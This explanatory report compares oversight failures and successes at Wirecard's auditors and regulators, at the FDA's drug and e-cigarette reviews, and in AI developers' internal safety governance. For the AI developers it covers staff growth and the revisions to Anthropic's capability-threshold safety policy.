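KPMG had about 40 people investigating for six months, at a cost of around €10 million, and still could not settle the question. The partners did not cooperate fully. Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* lists what KPMG never received, including transaction data for 2016 to 2018, the partners' contracts with merchants, and bank confirmations for the trust accounts. KPMG verified that two partners had paid €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's bank, but it saw no bank statements for the roughly €1 billion that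 was supposed to be in escrow.

Wirecard published KPMG's report on 28 April 2020 and presented it as good news. Busvine reported for Reuters that chief executive Markus Braun said KPMG had found that the FT's allegations were "not true, full stop". But KPMG had said that it could not tell whether the revenue existed.

### EY's audits

EY approved Wirecard's accounts year after year. It signed off the 2018 accounts without qualification in April 2019, adding only a paragraph that drew attention to the Singapore allegations. Fourteen months later, during the audit of the 2019 accounts, the banks that supposedly held the €1.9 billion told EY that the confirmations it had received were forged.

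Auditors normally ask a bank directly how much a client has on deposit, because the client does not handle that evidence. The FT reported after the collapse that EY had not done this between 2016 and 2018 for the main escrow accounts, then said to be in Singapore, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. If that is right, EY could have made the most useful missing check, writing to the bank, without more staff or new powers.

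The German parliament set up a committee of inquiry in October 2020, and the committee published its final report the following June (Bundestag, 2021). The committee strongly criticised EY. One of its members, Cansel Kiziltepe, said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", according to the Daily Herald. Kiziltepe belonged to the same party as the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and was defending him at the time, so she had a reason to stress the auditor's share of the blame. The opposition parties had no such reason to protect EY's supervisors, and their own 675-page report concentrated on the authorities.

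### The accounting watchdog

At the time, Germany checked listed companies' accounts in two stages. A private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first. The financial regulator BaFin stepped in only if a company refused to cooperate, rejected the findings, or gave BaFin substantial reason to doubt FREP's work. FREP had about 15 accounting specialists and a budget of €6.2 million. It carried out 80 to 100 full examinations a year in a market of about 550 companies.

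According to ESMA, a FREP examination normally involved five people, two of whom did most of the work while the other three voted on the result. The two who examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts had about 26 years' experience on average. News reports after the collapse claimed, by contrast, that FREP had assigned a single person to Wirecard.

FREP selected those accounts in December 2014 because it was Wirecard's turn. During the examination, the FT questioned Wirecard's accounting, a little-known research firm, Zatarra, accused it of fraud, and a whistle-blower wrote to FREP about money that seemed to be missing from the subsidiaries' books. FREP closed the case in December 2016 without finding an error. ESMA concluded that FREP had concentrated on minor items, had not followed up the allegations properly and had shown too little scepticism. FREP never spoke to the whistle-blower, who had offered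 to talk, because it believed confidentiality rules prevented it.

FREP then did not examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. It selected about four fifths of its examinations by rotation and random sampling, and a company it had just examined normally went to the back of the queue. FREP could bring a company forward if new risks appeared, but its list of 14 risk factors did not include unusually fast growth. ESMA recommended that FREP start looking for large changes in revenue and other figures. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that fast loan growth at banks is a better warning sign than current profits.

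FREP began a second examination in February 2019, after the FT reported on the forged contracts in Singapore. Between March and May, the newspaper published three more articles, which questioned whether the partner business existed. FREP knew of them but did not widen its examination until October. It told ESMA that it had doubted the articles because German newspapers had not covered them in much detail, Wirecard's share price had barely reacted, the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to invest €900 million, and BaFin had filed a complaint against the journalists.

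FREP then paused its work to wait for KPMG. It also told ESMA that it does not assume top managers are involved in a fraud when the management board commissions the investigation. This approach is reasonable for a fraud by junior employees, but it means dishonest managers can easily look innocent by commissioning an investigation.

### BaFin and the short sellers

BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company rather than a financial one. The revenue from the partners went through subsidiaries in Dubai, Dublin and Germany, none of which was the bank, so extra bank supervisors would mostly have examined a part of the group that this revenue did not pass through. BaFin's accounting team had about ten people, six of whom reviewed financial statements, and it depended on FREP for nearly all its information about the examinations.

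BaFin's market abuse team could act directly. On 1 February 2019, two days after the first article about Singapore, it opened an investigation into possible market manipulation by short sellers. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. On 18 February BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists on suspicion of manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

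BaFin had some grounds to suspect short sellers. Investors had apparently bet against Wirecard around the time of the Zatarra report in 2016, and spreading false rumours to profit from a falling price is a crime. BaFin also took the Singapore allegations seriously enough to ask FREP on 15 February to examine them. But short sellers can also profit from true reports, so BaFin's investigation of the trading could not show whether Wirecard's accounts were right. FREP's examination might have shown that, but it took 17 months.

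The complaint also weakened the other layers of oversight. FREP counted it as evidence against the FT's articles, although ESMA points out that it concerned trading, not whether the articles were true. BaFin's market abuse and accounting teams said they had not known about the FT's articles of March to May 2019, although BaFin subscribed to press reports that included the newspaper.

ESMA had itself issued a positive opinion on the short-selling ban, and its later review did not assess the ban. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, complained that the review had not looked at how BaFin handled the FT's warnings. The complaint is partly unfair, since the review criticises both BaFin and FREP for neglecting press reports, but the review does leave out the decisions that did most to discredit the reporters.

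BaFin also had conflicts of interest. Some members of its market abuse team had traded securities linked to Wirecard, and it had no full record of its staff's holdings. It reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had interfered, but considered the risk of interference too high. The parliamentary inquiry later blamed finance minister Olaf Scholz as well as EY, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021).

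### When controls are deceived

Coinbase's controls fell behind, and anyone who looked at the backlog could see the problem. The people checking Wirecard were deceived, which is harder to notice because a check that relies on a forged document can be finished on time and still produce the wrong result. More checks of this kind make the company look safer than it is.

More staff would probably have changed little. ESMA judged that both FREP and BaFin had enough people for their normal work and had given Wirecard enough attention. FREP's first examination took 19 and a half months, against an average of eight, partly because the team was busy with other cases, but ESMA thought the delay had most likely made no significant difference to the findings. Neither body could have carried out an investigation like KPMG's, which cost more than FREP's whole annual budget, but KPMG did not get the decisive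 documents either.

A few FT reporters made more progress because they looked for evidence that Wirecard did not control. They visited the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that some were tiny and others did not exist. They also contacted 34 customers whose payments one partner had supposedly processed. Fifteen said they had never heard of the partner, and another eight had gone out of business before the payments supposedly took place.

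FREP could not have done the same, because it could question only the company and people the company named, and it believed its confidentiality rules barred it from asking third parties whether a contract was genuine. Once BaFin took over a case, it could question auditors and inspect offices, but it said it could not demand account information from banks in an accounting examination. FREP and BaFin also each thought the other should handle suspected fraud by top managers. They had discussed the question at a meeting in October 2015 but left with different ideas of what they had agreed.

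Broader powers would therefore have helped FREP and BaFin only if they had suspected enough to use them. FREP was already examining Wirecard in spring 2019 and could have asked about the partners without any new law. Scepticism would have made the most difference at EY, which had the best combination of access and authority.

The layers also failed together. In the earlier worked example, four independent layers that each cover 60% of the work miss fewer than 3% of faults. If all four check the same 60%, they miss 40%, the same as a single layer. Wirecard's overseers were closer to a single layer, because most of their evidence came from the same managers and each was reassured by the others. FREP waited for KPMG, BaFin waited for FREP, and investors could cite EY's audit opinions.

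### Reforms, sanctions and the trial

In 2021 Germany passed a law to strengthen the integrity of its financial markets. The law abolished the two-stage system, and since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts. BaFin also gained wider powers to question third parties and search premises. Listed companies must have an audit committee and adequate systems for internal control and risk management, and they must change auditors at least every ten years. Auditors face higher liability for mistakes, and BaFin's staff can no longer trade freely in the shares of companies it supervises.

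These changes deal well with the gaps in the regulators' powers. They are less certain to make auditors and regulators more sceptical, although a new auditor has less reason to defend old judgements and BaFin can no longer assume that another body is responsible for the accounts.

In April 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY and five individual auditors. EY's fine was €500,000, and the firm was also banned for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and other companies of public interest. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, which was tiny compared with investors' losses. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

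Braun has been in custody since July 2020 and has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. He says that the partner business was real and that Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. Marsalek fled in 2020 and is still missing. In September 2026 the judges dismissed Braun's theory as speculation and said they had found no sign that the partner business had existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

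## Two outcomes at the US drug regulator: medicines and e-cigarettes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and, since 2016, new e-cigarettes. In the late 1980s it took more than two years to review a typical medicine, and by 2001 it took about half as long. Its reviews of e-cigarettes are still years late. Because one agency runs both programmes, comparing them helps show what lets an overseer keep up with its workload.

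### The backlog of medicines before 1992

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send the FDA its trial results and details of how it makes the drug. A team of physicians, chemists, statisticians and other specialists judges whether the benefits justify the risks. In the late 1980s, this review took a median of 29 months, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade body. The FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2005) attributes the delay to a shortage of staff and says the agency could not afford computers for all its reviewers. AIDS patients were waiting for drugs that people in other countries could already take.

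Some scholars also blamed the delays on the FDA's caution. Olson (2002) explains that the agency did not want to approve a drug that later caused a tragedy. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect a congressional hearing, whereas hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because a good drug came late. If caution was the main cause, hiring more reviewers would have changed little.

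### How the fees and deadlines work

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed both problems. It introduced user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund the regulator's review of their products. In return, the FDA agreed to complete 90% of its reviews within 12 months, or within six for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard deadline fell to ten months.

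Drug companies originally paid a fee for each application, plus yearly fees for each factory and each product without a generic rival. The yearly fees gave the FDA some income that did not depend on the number of applications. But fee income did not closely track workload at first, as GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) shows. Between fiscal 1998 and 2002, the FDA collected $57 million less than expected because companies submitted fewer applications, while new duties such as meeting companies during drug trials added to reviewers' work. Since the 2002 renewal, the FDA has adjusted total fees for workload as well as inflation. By fiscal 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

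Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect the fees only if it spends at least as much from its ordinary budget on drug review as it did in a base year, adjusted for inflation.

The number of people reviewing drugs grew by 84% in eight years, although the FDA as a whole shrank slightly:

| FDA staff (full-time equivalents) | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of drugs and biological products | 1,277 | 2,346 |
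| Everything else | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Total | 9,013 | 8,917 |

From 1993 to 2001, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months to 14, and the median for a priority drug fell from 21 months to 6. These times include any months a company spent answering the FDA's objections. Approvals later slowed for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2000 and 2001.

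The extra staff probably explain much of the improvement. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. The estimate cannot hold for the whole expansion, because a thousand extra reviewers would then have shortened reviews by 33 months, which is longer than a typical review took at any point in that decade. The deadlines also came with the money, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

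The medicines workload grew slowly compared with ValuJet's fleet or Starling's customers. According to the white paper, applications for new drugs rose by just over 50% between 1993 and 2004, or about 4% a year. The review staff grew by about 6% a year from 1992 to 2004. The medicines case is good evidence that a regulator can use fees to clear a backlog and keep up with steady growth, but it doesn't show that fees would be enough if the work doubled every year.

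### The cost to the FDA's other work

While drug review expanded, staff for the FDA's other work fell by 15%. GAO traced this partly to the minimum-spending rule meant to protect public funding. The FDA could not tell exactly how much it had spent on drug review until the year was over, so it overspent to be sure of meeting the minimum. Congress also failed to fund about $250 million of mandatory pay rises between 1994 and 2001, and the FDA covered them by cutting staff in programmes other than drug review. It inspected medical device makers less often and stopped routine inspections of makers of lower-risk devices.

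In 2025, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that the agency might have to cut other work again to meet the spending minimum.

Even within drug regulation, the money was unevenly spread. Until the 2002 renewal, companies' fees could not pay for much of the monitoring of drugs after approval. The FDA then planned to spend $71 million of fees on this monitoring over five years and to hire 100 people for it. The agency had become much faster at approving drugs a decade before it had the fee money to monitor them properly.

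The reviewers were under strain too. From 1998 to 2000, 10.5% of the FDA's medical officers left each year, compared with 4.7% at the National Institutes of Health. FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Reviewers facing a deadline may approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts about it. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its maker later withdrew it or it received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They found such problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of other drugs.

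The FDA replied in the journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted some mistakes, including four or five missing black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed warnings too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 had belonged in the second group, the percentages would have been about 10% and 7%, narrowing the gap, so the result could depend on how a handful of records were classified.

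Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first looking at when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. After the deadlines began, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the rate dropped again after the deadline. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month once it was ten. The bunching moved when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

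The same study compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the drug was and how experienced its maker was. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

This second finding is much less secure. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study and Carpenter was defending his own earlier result.

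The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was similar before and after the law. GAO found that companies withdrew 6 of the 193 approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.1%) and 9 of the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.5%). The rate for drugs approved between 1997 and 2000 alone was 5.3%, but the FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to compare such short periods. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA approvals, but there is only weak evidence that they made the drugs less safe.

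A reviewer with doubts about a drug can meet the deadline without approving it, because a letter listing the problems also counts as a completed review. The company can then try again. The share of standard applications approved on the first attempt fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001, which means the FDA was meeting its deadlines partly by sending more applications back. That is safer than rushing approvals, but it means the record of met deadlines understates the wait for a final decision. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, which could reduce the pressure on reviewers.

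### Whether fees make the FDA dependent on drug companies

Fees paid for 7% of drug review in fiscal 1993 and nearly half by 2001. About half of the FDA's budget now comes from its various user fees. Critics argue that an agency this reliant on companies' money will be reluctant to refuse their products. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) cites a survey by the consumer group Public Citizen, covering only three years, in which FDA physicians named 27 drugs that the agency had approved despite their opposition. But reviewers often disagree, and without a similar survey from before 1992, nobody can tell whether the fees made such cases more common.

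The design of the fees makes it hard for a drug company to buy an approval. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and reviewers generally do not know what it has paid. The company also can't take its application to another US regulator, whereas a company like Wirecard chooses its auditor.

Companies have more influence over the terms of the programme. The law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates the next set of deadlines and fees with the industry before Congress votes. Without a renewal, the agency could no longer collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers. Minutes published by the FDA (2026) show its officials and representatives of drug companies and their trade bodies discussing how to set the next round of fees. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that, in another session, industry representatives asked why payroll spending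 from fees had risen in a year of staff cuts. Companies that pay the fees can reasonably ask this, but few oversight bodies have to explain their payroll to the firms they oversee.

The early fees went mainly to faster review, which companies wanted, and much less to monitoring drugs already on sale, which could cost companies money. Dependence on fees therefore seems to have affected which work the FDA could fund more than which drugs it approved. This distinction also matters for proposals to charge AI developers for their oversight.

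### Juul and the delayed rules

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that people inhale. The FDA first tried to regulate them as medicines, which would have required approval before sale. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had to treat them as tobacco products unless their sellers made medical claims. A 2009 law had given the agency power over cigarettes and let it extend that power to other tobacco products by rule. It did not finish the rule for e-cigarettes until May 2016.

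Juul went on sale in June 2015, while the FDA was still working on the rule. The device looked like a USB stick, and its liquid contained nicotine salts, which let users inhale a strong dose without much harshness. Sales rose from 2.2 million devices in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Under the 2016 rule, products already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due in August 2018. In 2017 the FDA postponed that deadline to August 2022. It wanted time to write clearer standards, and it hoped that e-cigarettes would help adults stop smoking. In the government's yearly survey, the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019.

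Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA had no power to postpone the applications for so long. The judge ordered companies to apply by May 2020, a deadline later extended to 9 September because of the pandemic. More reviewers would not have prevented the FDA's delay, because the agency had chosen to wait.

### Applications for millions of products

By the September deadline, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products, about 4.5 million of them from one company. The number was so high partly because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product.

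The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. The agency started with the applications it could reject quickly. It refused to process the one for the 4.5 million products because the paperwork was incomplete, and by September 2021 it had denied about 946,000 flavoured products for lack of evidence that they benefited adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk to young people. These decisions covered more than 90% of the products within a year, but the rest included the best-selling brands. The FDA denied Juul's application in June 2022, and a court suspended the decision a day later. The agency withdrew the denial in 2024 and authorised Juul in July 2025, almost five years after the company applied, and Juul stayed on sale throughout that time.

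Tobacco fees did not grow with this work. The 2009 law charges companies that make or import cigarettes, cigars, snuff, chewing tobacco, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco, but e-cigarette makers pay no fee. The law fixes the total at $712 million a year from fiscal 2019 on, with no adjustment for inflation or workload.

A year's tobacco fees come to more than twice the $332 million that the FDA expected to spend on all drug review in 2002, or about 50% more after inflation. But the fees also have to pay for research, public health campaigns and the regulation of cigarettes. Even if the FDA had spent a full year's fees on the 2020 applications, it would have had about $110 for each product.

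A fee for each application would have both paid for the review work and reduced it. At $1,000 per product, far less than the fee for a drug application, the company with 4.5 million products would have owed $4.5 billion, so it would presumably have applied for fewer.

### Reviews and illegal sales in 2026

The backlog remains. In *Tobacco Products* (September 2026), GAO urged the FDA to monitor how long its reviews take. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes how the agency routinely misses its legal deadline and how it plans to simplify its process.

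Most e-cigarettes on sale may now be illegal. Burr (2026) puts the share at 86% in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*. Burr, a former senator from the biggest tobacco-growing state, blames the FDA for authorising so few products despite collecting more than $10 billion in fees. Slow review probably pushes some customers towards illegal products. But many of those products are sweet-flavoured disposables that the FDA might never authorise, and sellers who ignore the law have no reason to care how long an application takes. Reducing illegal sales therefore also requires inspectors and customs officers.

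The FDA has recently become more permissive. Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that new guidelines in May opened the way for more unauthorised products and surprised senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre. The FDA has also authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) describes an agency memo that found them not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones. Allowing more products will shorten the queue, but R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* suggests that a better test is whether reform helps adults give up cigarettes without making it easier for young people to start vaping.

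### Why capacity followed the workload in medicines

| | Medicines | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | Before sale | Mostly after sale had begun |
| Fees from applicants | Yes, with a total that rises with workload | None |
| Applications | 101 to 134 a year for new products, 1998 to 2001 | More than 6.5 million products by September 2020 |
| Effect of a late review on the applicant | No sales | Sales usually continue |

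The timing of review was probably the most important difference, because it changed what companies wanted from the FDA. A drug company loses sales every month it waits for approval, so it gains from a well-staffed regulator and may be willing to pay for one. The drug industry supported the 1992 law. An e-cigarette maker with a product already on sale could keep selling it while the FDA fell behind, and a quicker decision might have ended its business.

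Timing also affected the number of applications. A drug maker must run years of trials before it can apply, so there are few applications, and those trials cost far more than the fee. E-cigarette makers had spent years adding flavours and strengths without needing permission, then had to apply for all of them at once. Fees from these companies would have paid for more reviewers, but many were small shops that mixed their own liquids and could not have paid anything close to a drug company's fee.

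The tobacco law also required FDA approval before new products could be sold, but this had little effect on e-cigarettes because the FDA chose not to enforce it against those already on the market. By the time a court intervened, millions of people were using e-cigarettes, and banning them all until the FDA finished its reviews might have led some users to return to cigarettes.

Requiring approval before sale also does harm when the regulator is short of staff, as in the 1980s, when patients had to wait for useful drugs. R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA’s Tobacco Review Delays* (2026) makes the same argument about smokers, noting that smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year. But companies waiting to sell a drug have a strong reason to complain about a shortage of reviewers, and in 1992 their complaints helped secure the money to end it.

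## Safety governance and internal audit inside AI developers

A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a medicine in the United States, but an AI developer can release a model without any regulator's approval. The developer's own managers decide whether the model is safe enough, following rules the company wrote. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the people who test models and enforce those rules can keep up with the rest of the company.

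### How fast Anthropic and OpenAI have grown

The main source on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the prospectus's figures on revenue and staff. The table lists these figures alongside press figures for earlier years and for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

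| | Earlier | Later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff | 85 (start of 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 62 |
| Anthropic, revenue | $1.16 billion (first half of 2025) | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | 14 |
| OpenAI, staff | 375 (February 2023) | 4,500 (March 2026) | 12 |
| OpenAI, revenue | $3.7 billion (2024) | $13.1 billion (2025) | 3.5 |

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to more than $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). It therefore doubled about every three months for more than two years, whereas ValuJet's fleet doubled every four months, and only for its first fourteen months. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, though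 the blogger Mowshowitz called it "not good growth" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's staff grew more slowly than its revenue. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that it grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, but Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, puts it below 200 late that year. Chief executive Dario Amodei put the number at about 950 in November 2024, and Anthropic then deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. Hiring later sped up again, and staff grew from about 2,300 in December 2025 to 5,300 ten months later, so more than half had joined in that time.

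OpenAI doubled its staff to 770 during 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) says the company had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The revenue figures in the table come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter.

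OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. OpenAI passed one billion active users in the summer of 2026, somewhat later than it had hoped, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and more than 1,900 of its customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September.

New models also arrive more often. Amodei told Kahn in late 2025 that Anthropic released one every three to four months. In the eleven months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, the company released at least Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and a separate model called Fable. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and had reached GPT-6.2 within another 15 months. Companies choose their own version numbers, so the numbers are a rough guide, but each release needs its own safety review.

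### What is known about safety staff

Neither company appears to publish a regular count of the people who work on safety. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's main costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion for computing, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Safety work falls under at least the first two, so the accounts don't show how much Anthropic spent on it.

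Kahn describes some of the groups involved: a safeguards team that maintains the software that screens what users ask and what Claude answers, "red-teamers" who look for ways around it, and a threat intelligence group that investigates suspicious users. Anthropic did not give the groups' sizes.

The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Even 30 would have been under 4% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023. The figure leaves out people who worked on nearer-term problems, such as misuse, and is more than two years old.

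Even without a count of safety staff, revenue per employee can give a rough estimate of how much more each of them has to cover. Anthropic's annualised revenue per employee rose from roughly $290,000 in January 2024 to about $12.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, a 44-fold increase. If safety staff had stayed the same share of the workforce, each of them would be responsible for 44 times as much business. Revenue is a poor measure of safety work, since one large customer may be easier to monitor than a thousand small ones. But safety staff would still have had to grow much faster than the rest of the workforce for their workload to stay the same.

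Anthropic also estimated in the prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year alone. The violations may range from trivial to dangerous, and the estimate leaves out violators Anthropic never caught. Anthropic's approach resembles Monzo's practice of accepting customers quickly and catching the bad ones later, which works only if the later checks are good.

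Rapid hiring also makes it harder for managers to know their own company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Kahn that she had probably been the leader "most skeptical and scared" of its growth, but the company had held together better than she expected. Her brother Dario had recently discovered a five-person team he did not know existed. A year later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Five people are a small sample for a company that size, and former employees are more likely than others to be dissatisfied. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its aim of showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

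### How a safety policy works

Most leading developers have a written safety policy built on capability thresholds. A threshold is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The policy sets out the safeguards that the company must have in place once a model reaches each threshold.

Staff test each new model for these abilities. If it reaches a threshold, or if the tests cannot rule that out, the company has to add the safeguards before release. Some safeguards, such as software that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, limit what users can do. Others protect the model from thieves, who could otherwise run it without restrictions. Senior managers then review the results and decide whether to release the model.

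Anthropic also writes periodic risk reports, which give its estimate of how much danger its models pose and its reasons. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the overall conclusion of the July 2026 report, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

The board is supposed to oversee all this. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it acts as a safety body. His reading is plausible, because choosing directors helps the trustees guard against reckless management but doesn't involve them in judging any particular model.

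OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. The company also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises management before a release.

The weak point in all these arrangements is that the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It included a pledge never to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The pledge was a kind of cap on capability growth, but Anthropic had imposed it on itself and could remove it.

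The first large revision of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, partly concerned the pace of testing. The original policy required a full round of tests at least every three months as a model improved. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed staff to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. This reason is sensible, but it is also what we would expect from an overseer running short of time. FDA reviewers had a similar problem when deadlines led them to skip training.

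Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard that accompanied those safeguards, which no longer had to prevent theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the model. Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. Protecting a model from trusted insiders is very difficult, so the original standard may have been unrealistic, but a safety policy is much less effective if the company relaxes the difficult requirements when they start to apply.

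The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pledge. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company would now pause only if it were at the frontier of AI development and there were a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said it made the change because tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not followed with rules of their own, and a single company could not meet some of the highest security standards without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

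In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which give outsiders more information than the old policy did. But the pledge was easier to check than a long written argument about risk. Growth caps on banks likewise worked better when they were based on a simple count, as at N26, than when they depended on the bank's own judgement, as at Monzo.

*Memorandum* reports that independent evaluators also noted that the new conditions are much harder to trigger. The first condition could be a particular problem because Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are close together at the top of Epoch AI's index, and a company roughly level with its rivals can always argue that pausing would give them the lead.

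Kaplan's argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on, but it was just as true in 2023. A pledge to stop is useful only if a company keeps it even when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. The old pledge might also have been counterproductive, because a company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a strong incentive to avoid finding that it has reached that threshold.

The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. That month it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so it has still slowed down since dropping the pledge.

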